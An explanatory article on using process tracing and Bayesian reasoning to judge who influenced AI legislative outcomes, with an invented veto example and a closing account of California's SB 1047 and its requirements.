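# Who Decided the Outcomes of Recent AI Legislative Fights: Tracing Influence on SB 1047, the EU AI Act and US Executive Orders

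## What it means to decide the outcome of an AI law

Governments began to write laws specifically for artificial intelligence in the early 2020s, and companies, researchers, advocacy groups and rival officials have tried to shape nearly all of them. Political scientists use process tracing to find out whose efforts mattered. They take a single outcome, such as a veto, a clause or a delay, list the competing explanations for it, and test each one against detailed evidence about the steps that led to it.

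Five recent disputes suit the method. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to take "reasonable care" to keep their most powerful models from causing critical harms (quoted in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, 2025). A year later he signed a narrower bill, SB 53, which *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of AI rules, lists as the first US state law on transparency and risk management for the most advanced models. New York then adopted its own law. In Europe, negotiators spent the end of 2023 arguing over what the EU's AI Act should require of general-purpose AI models, which can be used for many tasks, and after the Act passed the argument moved on to changing it. In January 2025 President Donald Trump revoked President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. Since 2025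 members of Congress have tried to stop the states from enforcing their own AI laws.

Even a veto, which looks like the simplest of these outcomes to explain, raises the question of who decided it. One governor signs the veto, but company lawyers, legislators, scientists, donors and the governor's own staff have all tried to influence the decision in the weeks before.

Several people can decide the outcome of an AI law, each in a different sense. The governor has the formal legal authority to sign or veto a bill. Other people's consent is also required, since a bill reaches the governor only if both houses of the legislature pass it. An adviser may persuade a governor who was likely to sign a bill to veto it. And somebody, often long before, determined which bill would reach the governor and what would happen if it failed.

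California's 2018 privacy act shows that someone who holds no office can shape the choices legislators face. A wealthy real estate developer paid for a ballot initiative, a measure on which Californians would have voted directly. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), legislators feared that voters would approve it and hurried through their own act to forestall it, relying partly on language from lobbyists and industry insiders that softened the requirements. Without the developer's threat, legislators would have had much less reason to act that year. He therefore has a strong claim to have brought about a privacy act in 2018, but the lobbyists have a better claim to have brought about its vague definitions and exceptions.

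### Three views of power

Political scientists worked out most of these distinctions in a long argument about who ran American cities. In 1957 Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power*, gave the definition from which most of the later argument starts: one person has power over another to the extent of getting the other to do what he or she would not have done anyway. He put this as a difference between two probabilities,

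$$M = p_1 - p_2$$

where $p_1$ is the chance of the response if the first person acts and $p_2$ the chance if the first person does not. (The letter stands for *Macht*, German for power.) Dahl's example is a student who has one chance in a hundred of reading a certain book over the holidays, and 99 in a hundred once his professor threatens to fail him, so the professor's power over his holiday reading is 0.98. Now suppose a governor would veto a bill with probability 0.70 if a certain company kept quiet, and 0.75 if it campaigned. The company's power over the veto is 0.05, however loudly it celebrates afterwards. Nobody can observe both numbers, because the governor faces the bill only once, and that is why the question needs a method.

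Dahl added two conditions that sound trivial but are important. The attempt at influence must come before the response, and the two people must have some connection. He imagines a corporation whose president gets instant obedience for every new policy. An investigator then discovers that the head of the sales department had proposed each policy to him beforehand. A record of who took which position, and when, would settle many arguments about who is in charge.

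Dahl applied a test of this sort to New Haven, Connecticut, for his book *Who Governs?* (1961). He looked at who had managed to get proposals adopted in urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations, and found that different people had the most influence in each area. On this view, power means winning open disputes, so when a city council votes five to four for a stadium over the neighbours' objections, the stadium's supporters have power.

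In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz used Dahl's own evidence to argue that the test missed half the subject. New Haven's mayor, Richard Lee, had a citizens' commission that hardly ever opposed him, and Dahl took this as a sign that it had little power. Bachrach and Baratz replied that the commission might just as plausibly have been so powerful that Lee never proposed anything it would dislike. A mayor who wants to raise the property tax, but drops the idea before telling anyone because local business would revolt, has yielded to business even though there is no vote to count.

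Agenda control is power over which proposals are ever put to a decision. In *Decisions and Nondecisions*, Bachrach and Baratz (1963) described "nondecision-making", the practice of confining decisions to "safe" issues. In their example, taken from a study of a small town, school administrators had real grievances but kept quiet because they knew the leaders' values and the town's habit of settling everything unanimously. Overlooking expected reactions can also lead an observer to overestimate someone's power. A president who sends Congress only the bills that a majority already likes will see every one enacted, but this would not show that he has power over Congress.

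Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, objected that the idea treats covert control by particular people and a general tilt in an institution's rules and habits as the same thing. The distinction is useful for studying a bill, because finding that a committee chair shelved a proposal at a company's request is very different from finding that the committee's rules make expensive proposals hard to pass, regardless of who asks.

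In 1974, the social theorist Steven Lukes added a third view, that power can also shape what people think they want, so that no grievance forms. *Lukes on power* (2010) quotes him calling this the "most effective and insidious use of power". The standard example is Gary, Indiana, where steelworkers breathed polluted air for years and did not press for a law against it.

That example also shows where the view is weakest. David Baldwin, in *The Faces of Power Revisited*, points out that Lukes's reading of Gary assumes that cleaner air would not have eliminated any jobs. If jobs would have been lost, the steelworkers may have understood their position and chosen the wages. An investigator can't say that someone has been led to want the wrong thing without some account of what that person would otherwise want, and such accounts are hard to find.

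In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) looked for influence over beliefs by studying six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The 21 witnesses came overwhelmingly from the technology industry, and Leach traces how their accounts of AI made some kinds of regulation seem infeasible or even anti-American. This is good evidence about whose ideas senators heard, but much weaker evidence that those ideas changed what any senator wanted, since a senator who already disliked regulation could have invited witnesses who shared that view.

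Baldwin thinks it unfair to rank Dahl's view of power as the lowest of the three, as most accounts do, and he seems to be right. Dahl had written about agenda control as early as 1953, and once calculated that one could distinguish some 14,000 types of influence. In 1976 he also revised his definition to depend on what the powerful person prefers, which made it easier to include people whose reactions others merely anticipate. On Baldwin's account, the dispute was mostly about measurement. Nearly everyone could accept that a silent commission might have power, but they disagreed about how a researcher could tell. Counting only votes and public letters can therefore miss influence, though the [methods for detecting influence without conflict](#) are a separate subject.

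### Structural power

A firm can also have influence without arguing its case, donating or contacting anyone in government, because officials depend on its investment, jobs or technology. This is called structural power. Fairfield (2016), in *Structural Power in Latin America*, distinguishes it from the capacity for political engagement, such as lobbying and access to the press. If officials think a reform will drive investment away, they may rule it out without being asked.

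Fairfield's case is Chile, where the top 1 percent received more than 22 percent of national income and paid an average effective tax rate of about 15 percent. President Michelle Bachelet introduced a sweeping tax reform in 2014 to change that, but her government gave way on core parts of the bill that business opposed, as business owners warned of lost investment and unemployment. Business does not always win such contests. Fairfield's explanation is that structural power depends on officials believing that investment will really fall. Firms predict this about almost every tax, and officials often do not believe them. Lobbying can convince them, which is why the two kinds of power are hard to separate in practice. A company that announces it may leave a state is both lobbying and trying to use its structural power. Voters can also push back. Mass student protests in 2011 and 2012 had put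 the reform on Chile's agenda, but when no comparable movement backed the bill during its passage, business won its concessions.

Companies and governments also depend on each other. *Structural Power and Contemporary Politics* (Culpepper, 2016) gives the example of the biggest banks in the American market, which make most of their money there and so need the goodwill of American authorities as much as the authorities need them. Similarly, an AI developer can move its headquarters out of California more easily than it can stop selling to Californians, so moving gains it little if a law covers everyone who sells in the state.

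Some writers use "structural power" much more broadly, following Susan Strange, a scholar of international political economy, who defined it as the power to shape the frameworks within which others operate. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) applies her definition to AI and includes control over infrastructure, finance, deployment and even governance itself. That may be a fair description of the industry, but it is too broad to explain a single veto, since nearly every large actor turns out to have structural power. Evidence could at least contradict the narrower claim that particular officials feared losing particular firms.

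### A California bill

The procedure determines whose consent a bill needs and when. A California bill has to pass committees and then the floor in both the 80-member Assembly and the 40-member Senate. Bills that would cost the state a significant sum also go to each house's Appropriations Committee, which decides hundreds of them in one rapid hearing without testimony. A bill held there usually dies without a floor vote, and the committee's members don't have to explain why, which makes this a very pure form of agenda control.

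Under the *California Constitution*, the governor may sign a bill or return it with objections, and two-thirds of each house can then override the veto. The governor can also let a bill become law without signing it, but this is rare. The deadline is normally 12 days, according to California Globe's *Frequently Asked Questions About Governor’s Actions on Bills*, but it is 30 September for bills that arrive at the end of a session's second year, so much of the persuasion happens in September.

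California's legislature can override a governor's veto but almost never does, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Once California's governor vetoes a bill, lawmakers almost never challenge the decision* (2018). Micheli (2024), in *Data on California Veto Overrides*, dates the last override of a vetoed bill to July 1979 and of a budget item to February 1980. CalMatters (2024) found that nearly all of the 189 bills Newsom vetoed in 2024 had passed with more than two-thirds of legislators in favour, enough to override him. Dan Schnur, who teaches politics at Berkeley, attributed legislators' reluctance to party loyalty and self-protection, since an overridden governor tends to veto more bills, especially those of the members who voted against him.

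So legislators leave a formal power unused because of what they expect to happen next, which is the kind of thing Bachrach and Baratz had in mind. Such expectations also affect drafting. LAist reports that after a veto, lawmakers usually try again in the next session, often with a bill tailored to avoid another veto. A governor can therefore shape the text of a law long before it arrives for signature, and someone who compares only the final bill with the signature will miss that influence.

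### An EU law

In the European Union, only the Commission, the EU's executive, can formally propose most laws. Its draft goes to the European Parliament, which citizens elect, and to the Council, where ministers represent the 27 national governments. Each decides on its own version, and both must then adopt the same text.

The Council normally acts by qualified majority, which requires at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. Blocking a text on population grounds takes at least four governments, so negotiators know that the three most populous countries need only one more to join them.

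Small teams from the Parliament, the Council and the Commission usually reconcile the two versions in a closed negotiation called a trilogue. Their provisional deal then goes back to the Parliament and the Council for formal votes. Reopening the text is difficult by that stage, and the votes mostly confirm it. Hundreds of parliamentarians and 27 governments therefore formally decide on a text that a few dozen people may have negotiated in a room with no public transcript. Amending a law already in force requires a new Commission proposal and the same process, so the Commission again controls the starting text.

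### A presidential order, and a federal law that overrides the states

A US president can issue an executive order without anyone's vote. The order instructs federal agencies, and its legal force must come from the Constitution or an existing statute. It cannot appropriate money or repeal a law, and courts can strike it down. A later president can revoke it on the first day in office, but an agency that has issued a formal regulation under it generally has to go through a new rulemaking to withdraw that regulation. Because an order needs so few people's consent, the main people to study are those who drafted it and those who persuaded the president to want it, and neither group has to appear at a public hearing.

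Preemption, in which federal law overrides or forbids state law on the same subject, is much harder. The Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law, but Congress generally has to pass a statute first. That takes a majority in both houses, the president's signature, and, for most bills, the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. A budget bill can avoid the 60-vote rule, but only for provisions genuinely about the budget. The president can direct the Justice Department to sue a state over its AI law, but an executive order alone does not cancel a state statute.

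Federal preemption matters more as states pass their own AI laws. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes two laws from 2026. Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. California's SB 813 lets organisations that evaluate AI earn a state designation, but doesn't require developers to use them. A federal ban on state duties for AI developers would probably end the Illinois audits but might leave the California scheme untouched, so the fight over preemption is largely about how the ban defines what states may not do.

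## How to trace a decision step by step

Tracing a political decision takes seven steps: defining the outcome and the baseline, listing the rival explanations, writing down what each one predicts, building a dated sequence of events, collecting evidence, weighing it, and stating what remains open. In practice most people move back and forth between steps, since a surprising document can suggest a new explanation. But investigators should write down the predictions before they collect evidence, because once they have seen it, they can make almost any of it fit a favourite explanation.

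In a hypothetical case, a state legislature passes a bill requiring outside audits of large AI models, and the governor vetoes it. The state's biggest AI developer had opposed the bill, and the next day's newspapers report that the company killed it.

### The outcome and the baseline

The outcome being traced has to be narrow enough to have one explanation. "Why did Newsom veto the final text of SB 1047 instead of signing it?" is narrow enough because it concerns one date and one formal decider, the person or body with legal authority to make the decision. "Why did SB 1047 fail?" is too broad, because the answer could involve the drafting, the committees, the veto and the legislature's failure to override it. A long law contains many outcomes. Dür (2008) points out in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* that a group can win the one provision it cares about and lose everything else,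 so a single verdict on the whole law would hide its success.

The baseline is the earlier text or expected result against which a change counts as a gain or a loss. Without one, a defeat can look like a lack of influence when the group prevented something worse. For the invented veto, the baseline is the signed bill, under which developers would have had to pay for audits. For an amendment, it is the text before the amendment. Some researchers also use a "reversion point", the rule that would apply if nobody adopted anything new. *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially (2014)* found that considering a reversion point changes judgements of who succeeded in lobbying, but that different ways of including one gave largely similar results.

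Dür gives an example of how the choice of baseline can change a judgment of influence. A forum of oil companies opposed an EU fund to compensate for oil pollution, and the EU did not create the fund. The forum also wanted decisions on the subject moved to the international level, and they were. The researcher who studied the case judged the forum not particularly influential, because it had affected only technical questions. Dür would call it highly influential, because it got what it asked for when the outcome is measured against a baseline that includes the fund. No baseline can show whether the forum caused that outcome.

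The first published draft isn't always a neutral baseline either. Dür suggests that the European Commission probably anticipates the farm lobbies' reaction before it proposes any agricultural reform, so its first draft may already contain concessions to them. A sponsor can also ask for more than he expects to get. An investigator who uses that draft as the baseline will credit the sponsor's opponents with removing provisions that nobody seriously intended to pass.

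### Rival explanations

Evidence can support an explanation only in comparison with another concrete explanation. *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing* (Fairfield and Charman 2017) illustrates this with a murder case in which detectives find suspect A's glove at the scene. If the only other suspect is A's bitter ex-spouse, who could have planted it, the glove proves little. If the only other suspect is a stranger to A, the glove is strong evidence against A. "Somebody other than A did it" covers both possibilities, so nobody can say how likely the glove would be if that were true.

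"The company did not cause the veto" is vague in the same way. Better candidates for the invented case are:

- **The company persuaded him.** The governor would have signed the bill, and the company's arguments or pressure changed his mind.
- **He agreed on the merits.** He already thought the audits unworkable and would have vetoed the bill even if the company had kept quiet.
- **The state's technology department persuaded him.** The officials who would have had to run the audits advised him against them.

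The possibility that an official decided on the merits is easy to leave out, perhaps because it makes a dull story, but it is often the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. A governor who independently agrees with a company will make the same decision, and give much the same speech about it, as one whom the company persuaded.

Dür lists four ways groups exert influence: lobbying officials directly, campaigning in public, helping to choose the officials, and structural power. The third can complicate the tracing. Suppose the governor sincerely dislikes audits and won office with money from donors who dislike them too. It would be correct to say that the governor vetoed the bill on its merits, but the donors would have influenced the earlier election, which needs to be traced separately.

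### Four tests

For each explanation, the investigator writes down what evidence should exist if it is true, then asks how likely that evidence would be if a rival explanation were true. In 1997 the political scientist Stephen Van Evera sorted such predictions into four kinds of test.

A hoop test looks for evidence that must exist if an explanation is true. A murder suspect, for example, must have been in town that day. If he was elsewhere, he is innocent, but being in town does little to show guilt because thousands of other people were there too. A smoking-gun test looks for evidence that would strongly support an explanation but whose absence proves little. Finding a suspect over the body with the weapon strongly suggests guilt, but few murderers are found that way. A doubly decisive test can settle the matter either way. Security footage of a bank robber's face, for example, can identify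 the robber and clear the other suspects. A straw-in-the-wind test shifts the odds only slightly.

For the claim that the company persuaded the governor, the tests might look like this:

| Test | Evidence to look for | If it turns up | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | A company donation to his last campaign | Slight support | Slight doubt |
| Hoop | Contact between the company and his office while he was undecided | Slight support, since companies contact governors about most bills | Serious doubt |
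| Smoking gun | A staff email reporting that he meant to sign until the company called | Strong support | Slight doubt, since few people write such emails |
| Doubly decisive | A complete recording of the meeting at which he changed his mind, with the company's argument as the reason | Near proof | Near disproof, if the recording really is complete |

Doubly decisive evidence is rare in politics, and most of what an investigator finds is straw-in-the-wind evidence. The difficult part is usually deciding which test a missing document falls under. Some historians argue that American leaders who wanted to seize the Philippines plotted the 1898 war with Spain. Others reply that those leaders' diaries and private letters contain no sign of such a plot. Both sides accept this, but they disagree about whether plotters would have written anything down. The same question arises with lobbying. A missing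 email is close to a failed hoop test if an office does everything by email, but it is very weak evidence if the chief of staff prefers the telephone.

For this reason Fairfield and Charman think sorting evidence into named tests is unnecessary. Evidence can have any degree of strength, so they prefer to ask how much more likely it is under one explanation than under another. The four names are still useful as shorthand and as a reminder that finding a piece of evidence can matter much more, or much less, than failing to find it.

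### The sequence and the sources

A dated sequence lists every relevant event in order, including drafts, meetings, public statements, amendments and votes. It should cover both what the decider said and did at each stage and what lobbyists did. The most useful date is often the last one on which the decider still leaned against the final decision, because whatever changed his mind must have come later.

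The sequence also needs to start early enough to include drafting. Dür imagines a researcher who sees hardly any lobbying as an EU directive passes and concludes that interest groups were ineffective. That conclusion could be wrong, because the groups may have shaped the text before the Commission published it and so had no reason to lobby afterwards.

Two questions help to rank the sources that fill in the sequence. Did the person who made the record have a reason to mislead, and is the record independent of the others? A rough order, with the most trustworthy first, is:

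| Source | What it is good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Dated drafts | When a phrase or exemption entered the text | They seldom record who asked for the change |
| Emails and memos from the time | What staff believed and feared | Careful people telephone, and somebody chose which emails to release |
| Calendars and visitor logs | Who met whom, and when | They omit what people said, and many informal contacts |
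| Lobbying disclosures | Who paid to lobby, and on which bill | They mostly give sums of money, rarely the actual request |
| Interviews | Reasons, and connections nobody wrote down | Motive and memory |
| Leaks | Disputes that nobody would publish | The leaker chooses what to release and when |
| Memoirs | Admissions that embarrass the writer | They come late, and writers want to look good |

The order is only a default. A leaked draft can be excellent evidence of what the text contained on a certain day, even if the leaker withheld a later version. A lobbyist's admission that his client had no effect is stronger evidence than a claim of triumph, because the admission goes against his interest. According to Dür, researchers on the EU tend to interview Commission officials in Brussels because they are the easiest to reach, and those officials may have a stake in one version of events. Even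 honest people tend to remember the past in light of what they learned later, and to connect unrelated events.

Fairfield and Charman recommend treating the evidence as "this person said X", never as X. In their example, an adviser to a president tells a researcher that Congress agreed to negotiate over pensions after the president explained the crisis to the public. One explanation is that the president's appeals worked, and the rival is that his chief of staff bribed members of Congress. An adviser would probably tell this story if it were true, but an adviser covering up bribery might tell it too. So the investigator can't use one reliability score for the adviser on every question, because his reasons to lie depend on which explanation is correct.

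### Weighing the evidence

Van Evera's tests are a verbal version of a rule in probability theory, Bayes' rule, which gives the right way to revise a belief when new evidence arrives. Andrew Bennett, a political scientist at Georgetown University, restated the tests in those terms, and Fairfield and Charman developed a fuller version. For two rival explanations $H_1$ and $H_2$ and a piece of evidence $E$,

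$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid E)}{P(H_2 \mid E)} = \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H_1)}{P(E \mid H_2)}$$

The posterior odds equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The prior odds are how strongly the investigator favoured one explanation over the other before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are how strongly the investigator should favour it afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under that explanation than under the other.

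This example uses the invented veto again, with made-up numbers. The investigator considers only two explanations, that the company persuaded the governor or that he decided on the merits, and starts with even odds, 1 to 1. The investigator then finds an unusual objection in the veto message, that audits would expose trade secrets, which the company had made in a paper for legislators. The investigator gives this match a probability of 0.6 if the company persuaded the governor and 0.2 if he decided on the merits, since a sceptical governor might think of the objection himself. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.2 = 3, so the odds become 3 to 1 in favour of the company explanation, or 75 percent.

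For the hoop test, the investigator obtains the governor's calendar, his staff's emails and the phone logs, and finds no contact with the company or its allies while he was undecided. The probability of finding no contact is 0.05 if the company persuaded him and 0.5 if he decided on the merits. The ratio is 0.1, so the odds that the company persuaded him fall from 3:1 to 0.3:1, or a probability of about 23 percent. That is lower than before the investigator found the matching phrase.

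Failing to find direct proof changes the estimate far less than finding it would. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the released records would contain an email crediting the company with the veto if the company had caused it, and a 2 percent chance if it had not. Finding the email would multiply the odds of the company explanation by ten. The probability of not finding it is 0.8 under the company explanation and 0.98 under the merits explanation, so its absence would multiply the odds by about 0.82. That would lower a 50 percent probability to about 45 percent. Combined with the evidence already collected, it lowers the probability of the company explanation from 23 percent to about 20 percent.

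These percentages are right only if the list of explanations is complete, and so far it has left out the technology department. Suppose the department had also raised the trade-secrets objection, and all three explanations start out equally likely. If the department persuaded him, the matching phrase has a probability of 0.5, and the blank record of company contacts again has a probability of 0.5. The company explanation then ends up at about 8 percent, the merits at 26 and the department at 66. The odds between the company and the merits are still 0.3 to 1, but an investigator who never thought of the department would have concluded that the merits explanation was clearly the most likely.

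Fairfield and Charman suggest starting with either equal odds or odds that reflect what the investigator already knows about similar cases. Dür describes an American project that followed 98 policy issues and found that a group's money was a weak predictor of its success, and that business was only slightly more successful than other groups. That is a fairly good reason not to choose starting odds that strongly favor the company just because it is rich.

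Fairfield and Charman also measure evidence in decibels, or ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so that pieces of evidence can be combined by adding instead of multiplying. A ratio of 10 is 10 decibels, and a ratio of 1,000 is 30, the level they suggest for decisive evidence. In one of Bennett's illustrations, smoking-gun evidence has a probability of 0.2 if the explanation is true and 0.05 if it is false, which is about 6 decibels. Fairfield and Charman consider this too weak for a smoking gun, and by their standard so is the email about the governor.

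They apply the method to a 2005 reform in Chile that ended a tax subsidy for the rich. Fairfield argues that inequality had become prominent in that year's presidential campaign, the president publicly challenged the right-wing opposition to support the reform, and the opposition gave in to avoid being punished by voters. One rival explanation is that Chile's institutions encourage parties to reach consensus. Another is that the opposition's wealthy supporters had less money left in the subsidy and no longer cared much about it.

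People in the governing coalition told Fairfield that the coalition had considered ending the subsidy in several earlier reforms but dropped the idea each time because the right resisted. Fairfield and Charman count this as 30 decibels of evidence (1,000 to 1) against the consensus explanation, since the same institutions had failed to produce consensus every time before. They count it as only 3 decibels (about 2 to 1) against the declining-interest explanation, because the supporters' interest might have taken until 2005 to fall far enough. The former president and a finance ministry official also credited the public challenge, which adds 10 decibels (10 to 1) against each rival. Starting from even odds, the two pieces of evidence together make Fairfield's explanation about 10,000 times more likely than consensus and 20 times more likely than declining interest.

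The 10,000 looks much too high. Nearly all of it comes from one group of politicians describing their opponents' past behaviour, and the chance that such people are mistaken or tidying up the story is surely greater than one in a thousand. Evidence that depends on a source being right can't be much stronger than the source is reliable. The comparison between the two rivals is more persuasive. The same testimony almost rules out one and hardly affects the other. A general statement that the interviews "support" Fairfield's account would have concealed that difference.

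### Typical errors

A meeting shortly before a decision can be weak evidence of influence. If the company's chief executive meets the governor every month, a meeting ten days before the veto was likely whatever the reason for the veto. If the probability of such a meeting is 0.9 when the company influenced the veto and 0.8 when it didn't, the meeting raises a 50 percent estimate of influence only to 53 percent. Influence has to come before the response, as Dahl said, but so do many other things. Dür describes a well-known study by Maria Green Cowles of the European Round Table of Industrialists, a group of business leaders, and the Single European Act, the 1986 treaty that committed Europe to a single market. Cowles based her case for the group's influence partly on the timing of its campaign, which coincided with the revival of European integration in the mid-1980s. The timing is weak evidence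 by itself, because business groups tend to become active when integration looks possible. She also showed that the group had access to the main decision-makers and that its ideas appeared in their decisions, which is better evidence.

Claims about who influenced a decision are weak evidence if the speaker would make them whether or not they were true. A trade association that got the veto it wanted will probably tell its members that it was responsible, and the governor will say that nobody influenced him. Dür adds that some groups play down their influence to avoid provoking opponents into organising. Heavy lobbying is also weak evidence of influence, since a group may lobby hard for a lost cause to attract or satisfy members.

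An investigator can mistake one source for several. Suppose three newspapers report that the company's call changed the governor's mind. If each report has a likelihood ratio of 3 and they are independent, even odds rise to 27 to 1, or 96 percent. If all three reporters spoke to the same aide, there is only one piece of evidence, and the odds are 3 to 1. Fairfield and Charman point out that a source may depend on one the researcher found earlier or on one found later. For example, a researcher may hear a story from an informant in December and then find it in a newspaper from the previous May. The interview can't have influenced the article, but the informant may have learned the story by reading it. The investigator therefore has to ask how surprising the second report is *given the first one*, and often it is hardly surprising.

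**Treating missing evidence as disproof.** Lobbying behind closed doors leaves gaps in the record, and Dür warns that a strict researcher may conclude from them that no lobbying took place. The blank calendar in the invented case is strong evidence only because the investigator also had the emails and phone logs. On its own, it would have been much weaker evidence.

Investigators can go wrong by treating compatible explanations as rivals. Bayes' rule, in the form used here, requires explanations that exclude each other, but the governor may have disliked the bill and also taken his best argument from the company. Fairfield and Charman turn such explanations into mutually exclusive possibilities: one factor accounted for nearly all of the decision, both mattered but one mattered more, both mattered about equally, and so on. The boundaries between these are hard to draw. For a veto, it is usually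 easier to ask, as Dahl's definition does, whether the governor would have signed if the company had stayed silent, a question with only one true answer. But if the company's paper and the department's advice would each have been enough alone, he would still have vetoed the bill if either had been missing, so the investigator needs a separate explanation in which either was sufficient.

### Objections to the numbers

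Many political scientists do process tracing without arithmetic, and some think the arithmetic does harm. Zaks's *Updating Bayesian(s)* (2020) concluded that the Bayesian version, as it then stood, introduced more bias than it corrected on many points, but that it offered a useful framework for researchers who revise their explanations as they work.

The investigator has to make up the probabilities. Physicists can work out how likely each reading is from a theory and a description of the instrument, but no one can do the same for the chance that a governor's staff would write a certain email. Fairfield and Charman concede this, and add that numbers can make a vague judgement look precise. The method also takes many pages to apply. Their appendix on the Chilean reform is longer than Fairfield's original article, which covered that reform and three more cases. They found that a day or two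 of training was not enough, and that students' reasoning sometimes got worse before it got better.

Selective evidence is probably the more serious problem, because multiplying the ratios makes it worse. Five weak clues with a ratio of 2 each give 32 to 1, or 97 percent. If the investigator was a little too generous and the true ratio of each was 1.2, the five give about 2.5 to 1, or 71 percent. An investigator who believes the company did it will also tend to look for clues about the company, and the formula cannot correct for the clues he never looked for.

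Defenders reply that researchers have to make these judgements anyway. Bennett (2022), in *A Seminal Achievement*, repeats a remark by the political scientist Macartan Humphreys that Bayesian analysis makes them visible and more reliable. Someone who writes that a phone call "strongly suggests" company influence has also guessed how likely the call would have been without it, but has not stated the guess. Fairfield and Charman (2018), in *The Bayesian Foundations of Iterative Research*, quote statisticians who advise investigators to show how the evidence would change readers' opinions, whatever their initial opinion, and to present results from several starting points.

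In the two-explanation version of the invented case, the matching phrase and the blank records would move a reader who began 80 percent sure that the company was responsible to 55 percent, and one who began at 20 percent to 7. They still disagree, but both now think the company is less likely to be responsible. The investigator can also vary the likelihoods. If the matching phrase has a probability between 0.4 and 0.8 under the company explanation, and the blank records between 0.05 and 0.15, even starting odds lead to anything from 17 to 55 percent. "About 23 percent" is therefore too precise, and "probably not the company" is a fair summary.

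A sensitivity check can also show which judgement the conclusion depends on. The company explanation is at least as strong as the merits explanation if the chance that the company could have reached the governor without leaving any record was more than about one in six. People who know how that governor's office works could argue sensibly about that probability, but not about a bare claim that the company was or was not behind the veto. Fairfield and Charman are less keen on ranges because they think a range just moves the arbitrary choice from the number to its limits. They are right that ranges cannot make up for weak evidence, but a wide range at least shows the reader that the evidence is weak.

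Ranges and different starting odds can't correct for evidence that nobody collected. The best protection is the list of predictions written beforehand, provided it includes evidence that would count against each explanation, especially the favoured one. Fairfield and Charman expect the arithmetic to help little when every clue favours the same explanation or all the clues are weak. They think it helps most when scholars disagree and want to find out exactly where.

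### Stating what remains

A conclusion should state which explanation the evidence favours, which rivals it beats, by roughly how much, and what could reverse the result. In the invented veto, the evidence counts against the company and favours the technology department. But the department's lead over the merits explanation depends entirely on one guess about the wording of the veto message. A dated copy of the department's advice might confirm or eliminate that lead. If the department wrote its advice after reading the company's paper, the company may have influenced the veto through the department, and the advice becomes another outcome to explain.

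### Quicker ways to measure influence

Process tracing is slow, and researchers who want to compare many decisions often use something else. Preference attainment measures influence by how close the outcome is to what an actor wanted. Dür describes a version by Gerald Schneider and Konstantin Baltz, who studied 15 proposals from the European Commission and compared the opening position of the responsible ministry in each of four countries with the country's final position. If $g$ is what a group wants, $s$ the starting position and $f$ the final one, the group's influence is

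$$|g - s| - |g - f|$$

A researcher can place an AI rule on a scale from 0 (no duties) to 100 (very strict duties) and score each group by how much closer the rule moved to what it wanted. Suppose the ministry starts at 80 and the government ends at 30. A company that wanted 0 scores 80 − 30 = 50, and a campaign group that wanted 100 scores 20 − 70 = −50. A second company that also wanted 0 but never contacted anybody scores 50 too.

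As the silent company shows, preference attainment can register secret lobbying and structural power, since influence of any kind ought to affect the result, but it cannot distinguish influence from luck. It also depends on knowing what people really wanted, and interviews mostly reveal their bargaining positions. Finally, it misses influence over who holds office. If the ministry agreed with the company from the start, there is no change to measure and the company scores zero.

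A variant compares every pair of actors and gives a point to whichever wanted something closer to the outcome. The number of comparisons grows quickly, from 45 for 10 actors to 780 for 40. The method also gives low scores to actors with extreme positions, even those who moved the outcome a long way. When two researchers applied it to the 1992 UN climate convention, the United States scored far lower on influence than the EU or Japan, and Dür suspects this bias is the reason. A company that wanted no AI law and got a strict bill cut in half would also score low.

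The other shortcut is to ask insiders who mattered, usually in a survey. This is fairly simple, and a good informant will already have considered private meetings, public campaigns and structural power. But the answers measure reputation. Dür reports that campaign groups and business lobbyists each complain of having little influence on EU trade policy compared with the other. Experts may also just repeat the common belief that big companies are powerful, or the findings of earlier studies. And a survey that ranks a company first for influence rarely shows which clause the company changed.

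Dür recommends combining methods. Process tracing tends to underestimate influence, because an investigator who can't document one link may conclude that there was none. Preference attainment tends to overestimate it, because it counts lucky outcomes as influence. He admits that nobody has a rule for what to do when the methods disagree. For a single AI law, the investigator can at least use the disagreement to decide where to look next. A company that got nearly everything it wanted but hardly appears in the record was either lucky or active earlier and more privately than the traced events show. The next step is to move the starting date back and look for the people who wrote the first draft.

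## Who stopped California's SB 1047 in 2024

Gavin Newsom stopped SB 1047 by vetoing it on 29 September 2024, a month after both houses of California's legislature had passed it. It is unclear how much he was influenced by AI companies and their investors, who had campaigned against the bill all summer and whom its supporters blamed for the veto. Newsom was already warning against over-regulating AI in May, before most of the campaign began, and the public record doesn't show when he made up his mind.

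### What the bill required

SB 1047 applied only to the largest AI models. According to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, it covered models that cost at least $100 million and took $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations to train, as well as versions of them on which someone else had spent $10 million or more. Encode Justice, a youth group that backed the bill, told legislators that no model that large was public yet.

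According to the official summary in CalMatters' *SB 1047*, the final version of the bill would have required developers to write a safety and security protocol before training a covered model and to be able to shut the model down completely. They would have had to report safety incidents to the state attorney general and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which Jacobin's *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* describes as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers and created a Board of Frontier Models to approve changes to the thresholds, and it planned a public computing cluster called CalCompute.

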